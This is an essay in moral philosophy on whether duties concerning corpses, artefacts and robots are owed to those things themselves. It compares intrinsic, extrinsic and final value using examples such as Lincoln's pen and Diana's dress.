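# Intrinsic and extrinsic value as grounds for duties to corpses, artefacts and robots

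## What does it mean to owe a duty to a thing?

Moral philosophers distinguish between what a duty is about and who it is owed to. A tenant's duty not to wreck the kitchen is about the kitchen, but the tenant owes it to the landlord. Harder cases involve things that feel nothing but that many people think deserve careful handling, such as corpses, great paintings and robots built to seem alive.

Suppose a mortuary attendant cuts an ear from a corpse out of idle curiosity. Most people would say he did something wrong, but it is much less clear whom he wronged. The dead man's widow is an obvious candidate, because she cares what happens to her husband's body. Another is the dead man as he was while alive, whom philosophers call the ante-mortem person. He may have wanted to be buried whole. Perhaps the attendant wronged the corpse itself, or acted wrongly without wronging anyone.

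Each answer goes with a kind of duty. A direct duty is about a thing and also owed to that thing, so if the attendant wronged the corpse, he broke a direct duty. An indirect duty is about one thing but owed to someone else, such as the widow. An undirected duty is about a thing but owed to no one. The duty to be generous seems to be owed to no one, since a rich man who never gives anything away does wrong even though he owes no particular charity his money. Some philosophers doubt that there are any undirected duties, and think that if we looked longer we would always find someone to whom the duty is owed.

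One act can break several duties at once, so if the attendant wronged the widow, he did not necessarily wrong only her. Whether a duty is owed to anyone also doesn't determine how much it matters. Burning the last copy of a great poem may be far worse than breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, even if the lunch is owed to someone and the poem's survival is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* warns that the wrongness of an act does not by itself show the moral status of the thing acted upon.

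### The ordinary signs of owing

People rarely talk about the direction of duties, but they talk constantly about wronging one another. If a husband breaks his promise to be faithful, he does wrong, and he also wrongs his wife in particular, to adapt an example from an interview at Knowledge at Wharton. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, makes this the definition: an agent owes a duty to whichever party the agent would wrong by violating it. (The word "directed" covers direct and indirect duties alike, since both are owed to somebody.)

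Two other signs, apology and waiver, usually accompany the first. Jonker argues in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* that when you break a duty, the party you owed it to is the proper recipient of your apology and of any redress, and has the power to forgive you. That party can also waive the duty. If you promised to help a friend move house, the friend can release you from the promise. A neighbour who overheard the promise cannot release you, though he may think badly of you for not turning up.

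A corpse does poorly on both. The attendant can apologise to the widow, who may or may not forgive him. He can also say sorry over the body, as people do, though it is hard to tell whether the apology is meant for the body or for the man who died. The corpse could not have given him permission either. When a medical school has consent to dissect a body, that consent came from the person before death or from the relatives afterwards.

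That does not settle the matter, because a baby cannot waive a duty or accept an apology, yet almost everyone thinks that a person who hurts a baby wrongs the baby. Being able to do these things is evidence that a duty is owed to something, but being unable to do them is only weak evidence against it. The first sign, whether the thing can be wronged at all, matters most.

### Moral standing

A thing has moral standing if it can be wronged. Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, sets two conditions for moral standing. At least one moral agent must have a duty about how to treat the thing, and the agent must owe that duty to the thing itself. A thing that meets both conditions is a moral patient.

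Himma uses his dog to show why the second condition matters most. Even if the dog has no moral standing, you have a duty to Himma, its owner, not to kick it. The dog benefits, but a duty that protects a thing need not be owed to it. Similarly, some philosophers have argued that people should treat certain beings as if they had full moral status, because people who are callous towards them would become callous towards others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that these reasons, even if they are good, are for the sake of the others.

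Himma allows that standing can take a weak form, in which a being has only a claim that agents consider its well-being when they decide what to do. He thinks even this weak standing has some practical content, because it must at least rule out destroying the thing for no reason, which people generally suppose they may do to a stone.

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, leaves the definition less open than Himma does. He starts from a similar pair of conditions, except that the second requires agents to have their obligations for the thing's own sake. He explains a "sake" in terms of interests, and ties interests to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A car needs oil to run, a painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, and the moon needs to escape obliteration to go on existing. DeGrazia argues that none of them has an interest in the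 outcome, because nothing that happens to them is pleasant or unpleasant for them. In earlier work on moral status, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) call it uncontroversial that someone who gratuitously destroys a beautiful painting does not wrong the painting. If she acts wrongly, on their account, she wrongs people with legitimate claims over it.

They are probably right that most philosophers would agree about the painting. But a definition that mentions interests excludes the corpse without argument. Himma's definition suits the question better because it states what moral standing is without specifying what a thing must be like to have it.

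### Kant on duties "to" and duties "regarding"

Immanuel Kant distinguished the two kinds of duty in the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. In section 16 he argues that human beings have duties only to human beings, including themselves. He starts from the claim that a duty to someone is a moral constraint that the other party's will places on yours. In *Duties Regarding Nature*, Svoboda identifies two conditions that Kant builds on this claim. The party who binds you must be a person, and you must be able to meet that person in experience, because having a duty to someone involves striving for the ends that he or she has set, which requires an actual relation between the two of you.

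Minerals, plants and animals fail the first condition, and God and the angels, as far as humans can know, fail the second. People who believe that they have duties to a horse or a mountain have fallen into what Kant calls an "amphiboly", a confusion of two concepts. They have a duty regarding the horse and mistake it for a duty to the horse.

Section 17 explains where duties regarding nature come from. Kant first condemns the urge to destroy beautiful inanimate things in nature, such as crystal formations, for no reason, and he treats the beauty of plants in the same way. The vandal damages his own disposition to love a thing "even apart from any intention to use it", but he does the crystal no wrong. Kant thinks this disposition is not itself moral but prepares the way for morality, so wanton destruction violates a duty that each person owes to himself. Cruelty to animals violates the same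 duty more deeply, because it dulls a person's sympathy with suffering. Kant also counts gratitude to an old horse or dog for long service as part of what a person owes himself.

Readers disagree over how much protection Kant's account gives animals. On what Svoboda calls the traditional interpretation, cruelty to animals is wrong only because it makes people likelier to mistreat other people. If so, the protection is weak, because on this view someone who tortured dogs every weekend but treated people well would do nothing wrong. Svoboda argues instead that the duty not to be cruel rests on each person's duty to improve his own moral character, so cruelty violates it whether or not any other person suffers. Kant's wording favours Svoboda, since he describes the duties regarding both crystals and animals as duties to oneself in section 17. The duty is indirect on both readings, but it is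 owed to other people on the first and to oneself on the second.

Kant thinks that people can love crystals without wanting anything from them, and that it is bad to lose this ability, but he still denies that anyone owes a crystal anything.

### Wills and interests

Kant's starting point resembles what philosophers now call the will theory of owing, which says that you owe a duty to whoever controls it, meaning whoever can hold you to it or release you from it. The theory handles promises well. Suppose you promise a friend that you will visit his elderly parents. The parents stand to gain most from the visit, but your friend is the one who can release you, and you seem to owe the duty to him. The theory has more difficulty with babies and animals. They control no duties, so a strict will theorist has to say that nobody owes them anything, or else find someone to exercise control on their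 behalf.

The interest theory holds that you owe a duty to the party whose interests it serves or protects. It correctly implies that we can owe duties to babies and dogs, but it has trouble with promises. If you promise a friend that you will visit his parents, you owe the duty to him, yet his parents seem to have a greater interest in the visit. Defenders reply that the friend has a special interest, for example in being able to rely on what people promise him.

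The best-known use of the interest theory for the present question is the "interest principle" of Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*: the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. Feinberg was writing about rights, but most theorists treat your right against someone as the other side of a duty that he owes you, so the principle carries over. (The equation is disputed. Hedahl (2013), in *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, finds problems in the traditional attempts to identify owed duties with claim rights.)

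Feinberg gave two reasons for his principle. A holder of rights must be something that another person can represent, and nobody can represent a being without interests, since there is nothing to ask for on its behalf. A holder of rights must also be able to benefit in its own person, and a being without interests cannot be better or worse off. He argued that neither reason requires the holder to be intelligent. A dog cannot hire or instruct a lawyer or waive a claim, but neither can a small child, and trustees and attorneys regularly act for small children.

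Feinberg's example of what the principle shuts out is the Taj Mahal. People ought to look after it, and some people have that as their job. But it has no wishes, drives or aims, conscious or otherwise, and Feinberg thought that interests are made out of such things. The custodians can preserve the building or let it decay. They cannot help it or hurt it. Talk of what such objects "need" changes nothing, in his view: a car needs petrol to run, but an empty tank is no misfortune for the car. As for a dead man, the case against him is short, because what remains is "a mere corpse". (Feinberg went on to argue that some of the interests the man had while alive survive him, which is a different claim from saying that the corpse has any.)

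Someone who thinks the attendant wronged the corpse will want to dispute Feinberg's second reason, because what we owe someone doesn't always benefit them. You can owe a friend the truth even when a lie would do him more good, and it seems that people can owe respect without improving anyone's life. This is a fair objection to the interest theory, but it gives little support to the claim that we can owe duties to a corpse. You owe your friend the truth in such a case presumably because he has a mind and will of his own, which a corpse lacks.

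The rival theories don't support duties to corpses either. May discusses a third kind, which explains owing by the power to make demands, and Gilbert, in *Rights and Demands* (2025), treats someone's duty to you to do something as equivalent to your standing to demand that they do it. Hedahl proposes that when you owe someone a duty, how much its fulfilment matters to that person has a special significance. But a corpse makes no demands and nothing matters to it. May concludes that the control, demand and interest theories all face serious difficulties and that none can be dismissed out of hand, so their agreement about corpses doesn't prove that we owe corpses nothing. It does mean that anyone who believes in direct duties to a corpse needs a different account of owing from those philosophers developed for living people.

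### Kinds of value

Attempts to explain how we could owe a duty to a thing usually start with its value. Perhaps we can owe a thing something because it is valuable. Whether we do would then depend on what kind of value it has, and the terms for the different kinds are easy to confuse.

Intrinsic value depends only on what a thing is like in itself. Extrinsic value depends at least partly on a thing's relations to something else, such as its history, meaning or use. Symbolic value is extrinsic value that a thing has because it stands for something, as a flag does. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value is the value it has as a means to something else.

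Intrinsic value comes from what a thing is like in itself, and extrinsic value comes from something else. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value is the value it has for what it brings. Many writers also use "intrinsic" to mean "final". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), for instance, defines intrinsic value as non-instrumental value. This causes no confusion if everything valuable for its own sake is valuable because of what it is like in itself. Philosophers dispute that, since a dead mother's ring seems to matter to her daughter for its own sake and also because of whose it was.

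Himma separates two common meanings of "intrinsic value" in ethics. In the first, a thing has intrinsic value if rational agents typically value it as an end, as John Stuart Mill said of happiness. This is a claim about what people in fact pursue. In the second, a thing has intrinsic value if it is entitled to moral respect, that is, if it is a moral patient. Himma argues that pleasure has intrinsic value in the first sense but not the second. People pursue pleasure for its own sake, but nobody owes it anything, and it would be a kind of category mistake to think otherwise. You can owe it to a person to respect her pleasure, but she is the one you would wrong if you failed to.

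The example counts against a very common assumption, that intrinsic value grounds direct duties and extrinsic value can ground only indirect ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on environmental ethics, philosophers commonly agree that if something has intrinsic value, moral agents have at least a provisional direct duty to protect it or to refrain from damaging it. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, summarises the ethical literature on robots as holding that a robot warrants direct consideration if it has inherent value, and indirect consideration on the basis of some extrinsic value.

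It is not obvious that we owe duties to things with intrinsic value, or that duties concerning things with only extrinsic value are owed to people. Pleasure is worth pursuing for itself, yet nobody owes it anything, and Kant's crystals suggest that the same is true of things worth loving for themselves. Even if a thing is worth protecting for its own sake, it takes a further argument to show that we owe it to the thing to protect it, because a duty owed to no one would fit its value equally well. The definition of extrinsic value concerns only where the value comes from, so it doesn't settle who is owed a duty either. If a thing matters only through its ties to people, it is natural to suppose that the duty is owed to those people, but this does not follow from the definition.

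### Three claims about a corpse

With the assumption in place, the case of the ear turns into a puzzle. Each of these claims has something going for it, and they cannot all be true:

1. We owe respect to the corpse itself.
2. Only things with intrinsic moral value can be owed anything.
3. A corpse has no intrinsic moral value.

Many people find the first claim intuitive, and it is harder to explain away than it looks. The law professor Louis Schwartz tried a similar explanation for animal cruelty laws, saying that they exist to protect the feelings of animal lovers. Feinberg replied that animal lovers themselves would insist that the laws protect the animals, and that their feelings would be hard to explain unless they believed the animals deserved that protection. Similarly, the widow is upset about the ear because she thinks her husband's body should have been left alone, and she would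 be baffled to hear that the attendant's only offence was upsetting her. Her belief could still be false, in which case her distress would be real but the attendant would have wronged her and not the body.

Those who give up the first claim can say that the duty is owed to her, to the ante-mortem person, or to no one. Those who give up the third have to find some value in the corpse as it now is. Floridi takes the broadest approach, holding that every entity has some minimal moral worth as an "information object", something that can be described as a cluster of information.

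The second claim is the most ambiguous, because "intrinsic moral value" can have either of the two meanings that Himma separated. If it means moral standing, the claim is true by definition, and the puzzle becomes a disagreement about whether corpses have standing. If it means moral value that depends only on what a thing is like in itself, the claim is a substantial thesis. Someone could reasonably reject it, but would then have to explain how a dead body could be owed something because of whose body it was.

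## Can a thing be valuable for its own sake because of its relations?

If a dead body matters because of whose body it was, its value comes from its relation to a person who no longer exists. For most of the twentieth century, philosophers of value would usually have concluded that the body does not matter for its own sake, because they held that only a thing's own nature can make it valuable for its own sake. Since the 1980s, a growing number of philosophers have rejected this view, largely because of examples about a coat, a pen and a dress.

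### Moore's view and his test

G. E. Moore gave the older view its standard form in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and in later essays. He held that a thing's intrinsic value, which he equated with its value as an end, depends only on its intrinsic nature. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, explain which facts belong to a thing's nature on such a view. They include its relations to its own parts, such as a car's having four seats, but not its relations to anything outside it, such as the car's having once belonged to a film star.

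Moore tested for intrinsic value by imagining a thing existing in absolute isolation and asking whether it would still be good. A banknote fails this test because there would be nothing to buy with it. A pleasant experience seems to pass, as long as we also imagine the person having it.

Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* points out a flaw in the test in a footnote. A thing that exists alone is as rare as anything could be, so it would keep any value that came from its rarity, even though rarity depends on what else exists. Moore's own writings contain a better test. He thought that anything exactly like a thing with intrinsic value must have that value to the same degree. So we can imagine a duplicate that is alike in every internal respect but has a different history and surroundings, and ask whether it would be worth as much. If it would not, at least part of the original's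 value is extrinsic.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983), Korsgaard argues that philosophers have confused two distinctions. Goodness is intrinsic or extrinsic depending on where it comes from, and final or instrumental depending on how we value the thing. "Intrinsic" and "instrumental" are therefore not opposites, and if the two distinctions are independent, there are four combinations. The table illustrates them, with three examples from Parsons's *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties* (2016).

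| | Final value | Instrumental value |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic value** | a state of pleasure | a piece of chocolate |
| **Extrinsic value** | the pen with which Lincoln freed slaves | a dollar note |

Moore leaves two of these cells empty. He equated final value with intrinsic value, so he has no room for the pen. He has no room for the chocolate either, because chocolate is good only if there is somebody to enjoy it, and that is a fact about the chocolate's surroundings. (Parsons gets chocolate into the table by using a looser definition, on which value is intrinsic if it rests on an intrinsic property such as being made of chocolate, even when the property is good only for what it leads to.)

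On Korsgaard's reading, Kant leaves only the chocolate's cell empty. He thought that only a good will is good without any condition. People want happiness for its own sake, but Kant held that it is good only when a good will accompanies it, and that an impartial spectator could take no delight in a scoundrel's unbroken prosperity. Happiness is then a final good whose value depends on something else, which puts it in the same cell as the pen.

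Langton accepts that the two contrasts differ but thinks that the scheme needs more categories. Suppose Rudolph treasures his wedding ring because of his marriage. He values it for the sake of something else rather than for its own sake, but not as a means, since he would keep it even if it did nothing for him. Langton also separates what people value from what has value. A child may love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear is worth nothing, and penicillin was useful for thousands of years before anybody knew it was.

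### Does the value come from our caring?

Korsgaard argued that things become good because rational people take an interest in them and choose them. Something could then be good as an end and yet get its value from outside itself. If she is right, extrinsic final value is widespread, and the case for it hardly depends on whether anyone finds the pen example convincing.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think her explanation confuses the features that make a thing valuable with whatever gives those features their importance. In chess, for example, the position on the board makes a move legal, and human conventions are the reason the position has that effect. Similarly, suppose human desires confer value on a crystal, and people desire it for its shape. The crystal's value still rests on its shape, which is internal to it, so an exact duplicate would have the same value. In their terms the value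 is intrinsic, even though it would not exist without human desires. An example of final value that is extrinsic in this sense would have to be a thing that people have reason to value for its relations.

Langton objects to how Korsgaard applies her explanation to people. In the 1983 paper, a person's worth came from the power to confer value on other things. Korsgaard later wrote that human beings also confer value on themselves. Langton applies this to Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian student of Kant's philosophy who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. Herbert told Kant that she was indifferent to everything outside morality and felt superfluous, and she killed herself a few years later. If people have value only because they value themselves, Herbert was right that she did not matter. Langton thinks this is plainly false and that Kant would have agreed. She adds that the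 power to create value does not prove that its possessor has value, since chicken manure can produce good roses.

Erkan (2025) defends an amended version of Korsgaard's position against Langton and other critics in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*. Korsgaard now argues, in the manuscript *Natural History of the Good Selections* (2025), that whatever is good must be good for someone, which implies that a pen that was good for nobody would not be good at all.

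Langton's criticism damages the idea that all value comes from our caring, but not the idea of extrinsic value, which she argues can be perfectly objective. If happiness is good only when a person deserves it, its value depends on a relation but not on anyone's likes or dislikes. Similarly, whether Lincoln signed with this pen doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Whether his having done so makes the pen valuable is a separate question, which we have to answer by looking at the examples.

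### The coat, the pen and the dress

Korsgaard uses the example of a mink coat. People who want one will not swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka is warmer. They may put the coat on a list of things they have always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. But a coat is for keeping out the cold, and nobody would think about coats if the cold did not affect human bodies. Korsgaard concludes that people can value the coat for its own sake, on the condition that it is useful.

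An exact duplicate of the mink coat, hanging beside it in the shop, would be just as warm and glamorous and would fetch the same price. In a world where nobody feels cold or has heard of mink, the duplicate would have little value beyond its softness. The coat's value is therefore partly extrinsic, but it depends on circumstances that every similar coat nearby shares, not on anything that happened to this particular coat.

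Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that a thing's value for its own sake may rest partly on its relations, and sometimes even on its usefulness. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the order of 1863 that declared slaves in the rebel states free. The pen did its one important job long ago, and any other pen would have done it as well. Kagan suggests that the world is still richer for the pen's continued existence because of this history. A duplicate without that history would have none of this value, even if the two pens were physically indistinguishable.

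Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales. People value it just because it was hers, so an exact copy could not replace it. They say the same of Napoleon's hat and of a gun fired at Verdun, and add that if many of Napoleon's hats survive, each may be worth a good deal less. Duplicates also reduce the value of rare things. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley observed in 1965 that the post office could take away a rare stamp's value, without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more.

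So the pen and the dress fail the duplicate test even when the duplicate is next to the original, and the coat fails it only when we change the surroundings as well. All three have extrinsic value, but it does not follow that any of them has final value. A perfect forgery of a dollar note is not worth a dollar, because the wrong people printed it, yet few people think that real dollar notes are worth having for their own sake.

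Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, shows that we can value a thing for its own sake without thinking it irreplaceable, and vice versa. Someone who enjoys a song on the radio may value hearing it for its own sake and be just as happy to hear it later instead. Suppose Candace, while moving house, loses a ring that her partner got from a grandmother. She cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, but she has to find that very ring, because no other will give her partner the same connection with the past. Matthes, in *Engaging with the Past*, questions whether even things that people value for their history are irreplaceable.

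The case for final value therefore has to rest on something else. One objection is that people value the dress only as a means to a link with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a link may explain why people came to value the dress without being what they value it for. Someone who idolises Diana does not just find the dress useful. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen compare the dress to a wilderness untouched by humans, an example from the environmental philosopher John O'Neill. We can think the wilderness is valuable even if we could never go there, so its value can hardly lie in bringing us into contact with untouched nature.

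The wilderness is the more persuasive example. A devoted admirer of Diana might well admit that the dress would no longer matter if nobody could ever see it or know where it was.

### The thing or the state of affairs?

Followers of Moore can accept most of what people say about the dress and still deny that it has extrinsic final value. They say the value belongs to a state of affairs, the existence of a dress that belonged to Diana, rather than to the dress itself. Diana is external to the dress but part of that state, so the state has its value because of what it is like in itself, as Moore required. They treat the wilderness the same way, counting its being untouched as an internal feature of the valuable state.

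There are reasons for this reduction. Many philosophers connect value with preference, and someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple. Others connect value with what we ought to promote, and people promote states of affairs rather than objects. W. D. Ross concluded in 1930 that only facts can have ultimate value. The theory is also simpler if everything valuable is of one type, because it is hard to see how to add the value of a hat to the value of a state of affairs. If the reduction is right, it removes one argument for duties owed to corpses and artefacts, since nobody supposes that we could owe anything to a state of affairs.

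Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that the state gets its value from the thing, not the other way round. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that there is always a valuable state. We might think that people should preserve the dress without thinking that the world is better for having it. Kagan says the opposite about the pen, and according to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen he seems to think that the reduction might well succeed. Nor is it clear which state the reductionist should pick. It could be the dress's existence, or its continued existence given that it already exists. Perhaps all that matters is that it would be bad if someone deliberately destroyed the dress.

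The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested that the valuable state might instead be the dress's having belonged to Diana. This avoids the cart-before-the-horse objection, since it concerns the dress's history, not its existence. But it is a strange state to value, because people who treasure the dress do not usually think it was good that Diana owned it rather than some other dress.

The reduction rests on the assumption that the right response to value is always to prefer something or bring it about. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject this because we also cherish a dress, protect a wilderness and love a person, and these responses are directed at things and people. They cite Elizabeth Anderson's point that someone who loves a gravely ill man may wish him a quick and merciful death. Such love is not a preference for the state of affairs in which he exists.

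Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, defends the reduction with an argument about double counting. Suppose Charlie is valuable because he is kind. We can attribute the value to Charlie or to the state of Charlie's being kind, but attributing it to both counts the same value twice. Tucker chooses the state because it contains everything needed to explain the value, although he grants that the argument may not be decisive.

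It does not seem to be a mistake to ascribe value to both Charlie and a state of affairs involving him. We would be wrong to count both only if we added their values together as though they were independent. A man who owns a £300,000 house does not have £600,000 because his owning it is also a fact. If the state of affairs derives its value from Charlie, we can ascribe value to both and count it once. The appeal to explanation is more serious. We explain why Charlie is valuable by mentioning his kindness, but it does not follow that we value his kindness, or the fact that he has it, instead of Charlie.

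Tucker has a stronger objection to the phrase "value as an end". An end in the ordinary sense is a goal, and a pen cannot be anyone's goal, though owning or preserving it can. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concede this and prefer the phrase value "for its own sake".

### Tucker's objection to the examples

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, raises a different objection, which does not depend on whether things or states have value. He argues that the three examples fail by the standards of the philosophers who use them. He finds three accounts of final value in their writings and in related work, and tries to show that each excludes all three examples.

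On the simplest account, final value is underived: a thing has it only if it does not get its value from the value of something else. Health is good because it leads to happiness, so this value of health is derivative. Happiness is not good because of anything further. Tucker then applies the account to the pen:

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because the pen was instrumentally valuable. (Kagan says that most or all of the pen's final value is due to its instrumental role.)
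2. The pen was instrumentally valuable because something else, the result of the signing, was valuable.
3. So if the pen has final value, it has it because something else was valuable.

The last step assumes that "because" is transitive, so that if A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C. If so, the pen's value is derivative and cannot be final. The same applies to the coat, since Korsgaard makes its value depend on its usefulness. The dress needs a separate argument, because Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen attribute its value only to Diana's having owned it. Tucker replies that the dress would have a different value if she had been a villain, so its value must depend on the value of her life and actions.

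On another account, only things that deserve our care for their own sake have final value. Tucker takes this to mean that it is fitting to care about the thing, and not because it is fitting to care about something else. But it is fitting to care about the pen because it is fitting to care about emancipation, so Tucker thinks the pen does not qualify. The remaining account says that a finally valuable thing contributes to the value of the world directly, not through something else, and Tucker thinks the pen fails here for the same reason.

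A defender might weaken the requirement, so that a thing lacks final value only if its value comes *entirely* from the value of other things. Tucker answers that nearly everything would then count as valuable for its own sake. Even a knife would, because its usefulness depends partly on its own shape and only partly on the value of what it cuts.

The argument is valid, but its importance depends on whether "for its own sake" must mean "underived". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen acknowledge that in cases like Napoleon's hat, the final value of one thing comes from the importance of another. They call final value "ultimate", which gives Tucker some support, but they explain that they mean value that is not simply conducive to, or necessary for, something else of value. The pen could have this kind of value, since preserving it does nothing more for the people Lincoln freed.

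Tenen makes a similar point about family heirlooms. People value an heirloom because of a relative they love, and only if it belonged to that relative, so their valuing is derivative and conditional. Yet they cherish the heirloom in a way they do not cherish a digital photograph of the same relative. Tenen proposes that to value a thing for the sake of something else is to accept certain reasons because one wants the thing to contribute to that other thing. On this proposal, a person could value the pen for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it, as long as they do not want it to contribute to anything else.

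Langton is not persuaded, because she thinks people value the pen and the dress as Rudolph values his ring, for the sake of something else though not for their effects. She does mention a point from Jonathan Dancy that might help the other side. Some jokes are funny only when the person they make fun of is in the room. His presence is a condition of the joke's being funny, but we do not enjoy the joke for his sake. Lincoln's signature may likewise be only a condition of the pen's value. This is hard to believe, though, because people who care about the pen readily bring up Lincoln and the slaves.

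### What survives

In his dissertation, *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (2017), Tucker argues that the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, which he defines roughly as a capacity to arouse our sentiments. This value is extrinsic, since it depends on a relation between the thing and a person, but it is neither final nor instrumental, and it is always value for somebody. On his account, the pen seems valuable from everyone's point of view only because so many people feel strongly about Lincoln. He objects that his opponents infer that a thing is valuable from the fact that people value it, although one person may love what another hates.

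The complaint has some force against how they present the examples, but it is not quite fair to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, who note the same slip in Korsgaard and tie value to the responses a thing merits, not to those it happens to get. The real disagreement appears if everybody has forgotten Lincoln and the pen is lying unlabelled in an attic. On Tucker's account, it has no value to anyone who would feel nothing on learning its history, whereas Kagan can say that something precious is in the attic and nobody knows. Historians who find such things do talk as if they had discovered a value that was there all along, but they are also the people most likely to be moved by the find, so Tucker can explain their reaction too.

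He admits that some examples escape his objection. He is not sure how to apply it to O'Neill's untouched forest, because being untouched does not seem to derive value from any other valuable thing. He is confident that such cases have some other answer, but he does not give one. Rarity seems similar, though Michael Zimmerman has asked why it should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when other relational properties, such as being useful for sending letters, do not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and leave it to substantive theories of value.

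Not every relation can count. Parsons points out that if every property counts, however contrived, then everything is valuable as soon as one thing is. If it is good that chocolate exists, then it is good that there are things such that chocolate exists, and the Great Pyramid is one of them. He concludes that when we call one thing valuable and another not, we typically mean intrinsically valuable. That seems too strong, since a real dollar note is worth more than a perfect forgery. A more modest restriction would require the relation to involve the thing itself. Lincoln's having held a pen involves that pen, whereas the existence of chocolate has nothing in particular to do with the Pyramid.

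We can therefore no longer safely assume, as Moore did, that final value is the same as intrinsic value. The untouched forest is the best candidate for something valuable for its own sake because of a relation, while the case for the pen and the dress depends on whether derived value can be final. Critics and defenders of that case agree, however, that such things can matter because of their history and not merely because they are useful. Langton groups the pen with the wedding ring, and Tucker groups it with old letters and photographs, but neither thinks this makes it unimportant.

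A dead man's body resembles the dress more than the forest. His widow would not want to bury a perfect copy that had never been alive, so the body's value to her is extrinsic. That value also seems to derive from the value of the man. On Tucker's view, value derived in this way cannot be final, but on Tenen's it can. Even if the body's value is final, it does not follow that anyone owes the body anything.

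## Can value from outside a thing create duties owed to it?

People who think that we owe something to a dead body often argue from the body's value. For the widow's husband, the argument would go like this:

1. The body has final value because it was his.
2. If a thing has final value, people have reasons to treat it well for its own sake.
3. Some of these reasons are duties, such as the attendant's duty not to cut off the ear.
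4. So people owe those duties to the body.

Tucker would reject the first step, and someone might doubt that such reasons are ever strong enough to be duties. But even if the first three steps are true, they show only that the attendant had a duty about the body and why he had it, not whether he owed it to the body, to somebody else or to no one. The conclusion needs the further premise, easily taken for granted, that if people have a duty to treat a thing well for its own sake, they owe that duty to the thing.

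Every argument from a thing's final value to duties owed to it needs the premise that we owe duties to things with final value, whether that value is intrinsic or extrinsic. If this premise is false, the argument fails for intrinsic value as well as for extrinsic value.

The premise sounds right because it fits the cases that come to mind first, such as duties to animals, but it is harder to defend for corpses, artefacts and robots. If you have a duty to feed a hungry dog for its own sake, and not just to please its owner, it is natural to say that you owe this to the dog.

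### Pleasure, paintings and birds

Himma points out that people pursue pleasure for its own sake but nobody owes it anything, so valuing something as an end doesn't show that we have duties to it. He adds that we can also owe respect to someone nobody values, such as an orphan whom nobody happens to care about, because whether people value something as an end is a fact about their psychology, while whether it deserves respect is a moral question.

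Himma also reports a familiar complaint that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, confuse the two. If only happiness has intrinsic value, and intrinsic value is what earns respect, then we should respect happiness and regard people as containers for it. The complaint doesn't apply to a theory on which people have standing because they can reason, but it would apply to one on which episodes of reasoning are what has value, since a person would then matter only as the place where reasoning happens.

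A defender of the missing premise can fairly reply that pleasure is a state of mind, whereas a body is a solid object that people can wash, bury or cut. If we restrict the premise to such objects, pleasure is no longer a counterexample.

In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), the philosopher Frances Kamm distinguishes between things that count in their own right, things for whose sake we can act, and things to which we owe something. She illustrates the differences with a painting and a bird in a *Boston Review* essay on embryo research. A great painting is valuable in its own right, so nobody should wantonly destroy it. But we do not preserve it for its sake, because it has never perceived or felt anything and its continued existence cannot be good for it. When we spare a bird, we may well be acting for the bird's sake, even if the bird is worth less than the painting. Kamm adds in a note that the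 bird does not necessarily have a right to be spared.

A painting can give us a reason to preserve it even though we cannot act for its sake. Perhaps we can also act for a bird's sake without owing the bird anything. If Kamm is right about the bird, the missing premise is doubtful even for some creatures that can feel.

Whether we owe something to a thing affects when we may sacrifice it. Kamm (2005), in *Moral Status and Personal Identity*, argues that we may sometimes sacrifice one thing for the good of others even if it gives us reasons to protect it for its own sake, but that such sacrifices are especially hard to justify when a being has claims against us. In her essay on embryos, a couple at a fertility clinic have three embryos, cannot produce any more, and hope for at least two children. Two of the embryos are failing, and parts of the healthy one would save them both. Kamm thinks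 the couple may use it, although nobody may take the organs of one infant to save two others. Similarly, a picture restorer could cut up one canvas to patch two better ones if nothing else would save them. We might regret the loss, but we would not think he had been unfair to the painting.

Kamm agrees that harm is not the only form of disrespect, since it can be disrespectful to override a man's will for his own good. But neither an embryo nor a corpse has a will to override. Unlike an embryo, a corpse was once the body of someone who had a will, and if the attendant disregarded that will, it is more natural to say that he disrespected the man than that he disrespected the corpse.

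### Two uses of "sake"

The argument from value seems to rely on an ambiguity in "for its own sake". In the second step, the phrase means only that we have reason to treat the thing well apart from anything it is a means to. The missing premise is plausible when the phrase also means that we treat the thing well on its behalf. We can do both at once when we feed a dog, so the difference is easy to miss.

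In the blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), Chappell thinks we should ask both whether an object has final value and whether it is of "ultimate concern". An object is of ultimate concern if it gives us reasons on its own behalf, and not on behalf of something larger to whose value it contributes. A memento can have final value because it connects us to a person we love, and we may value that connection in its own right. But it has no interests for us to serve, so Chappell concludes that mementos are valuable for our sakes and not for their own.

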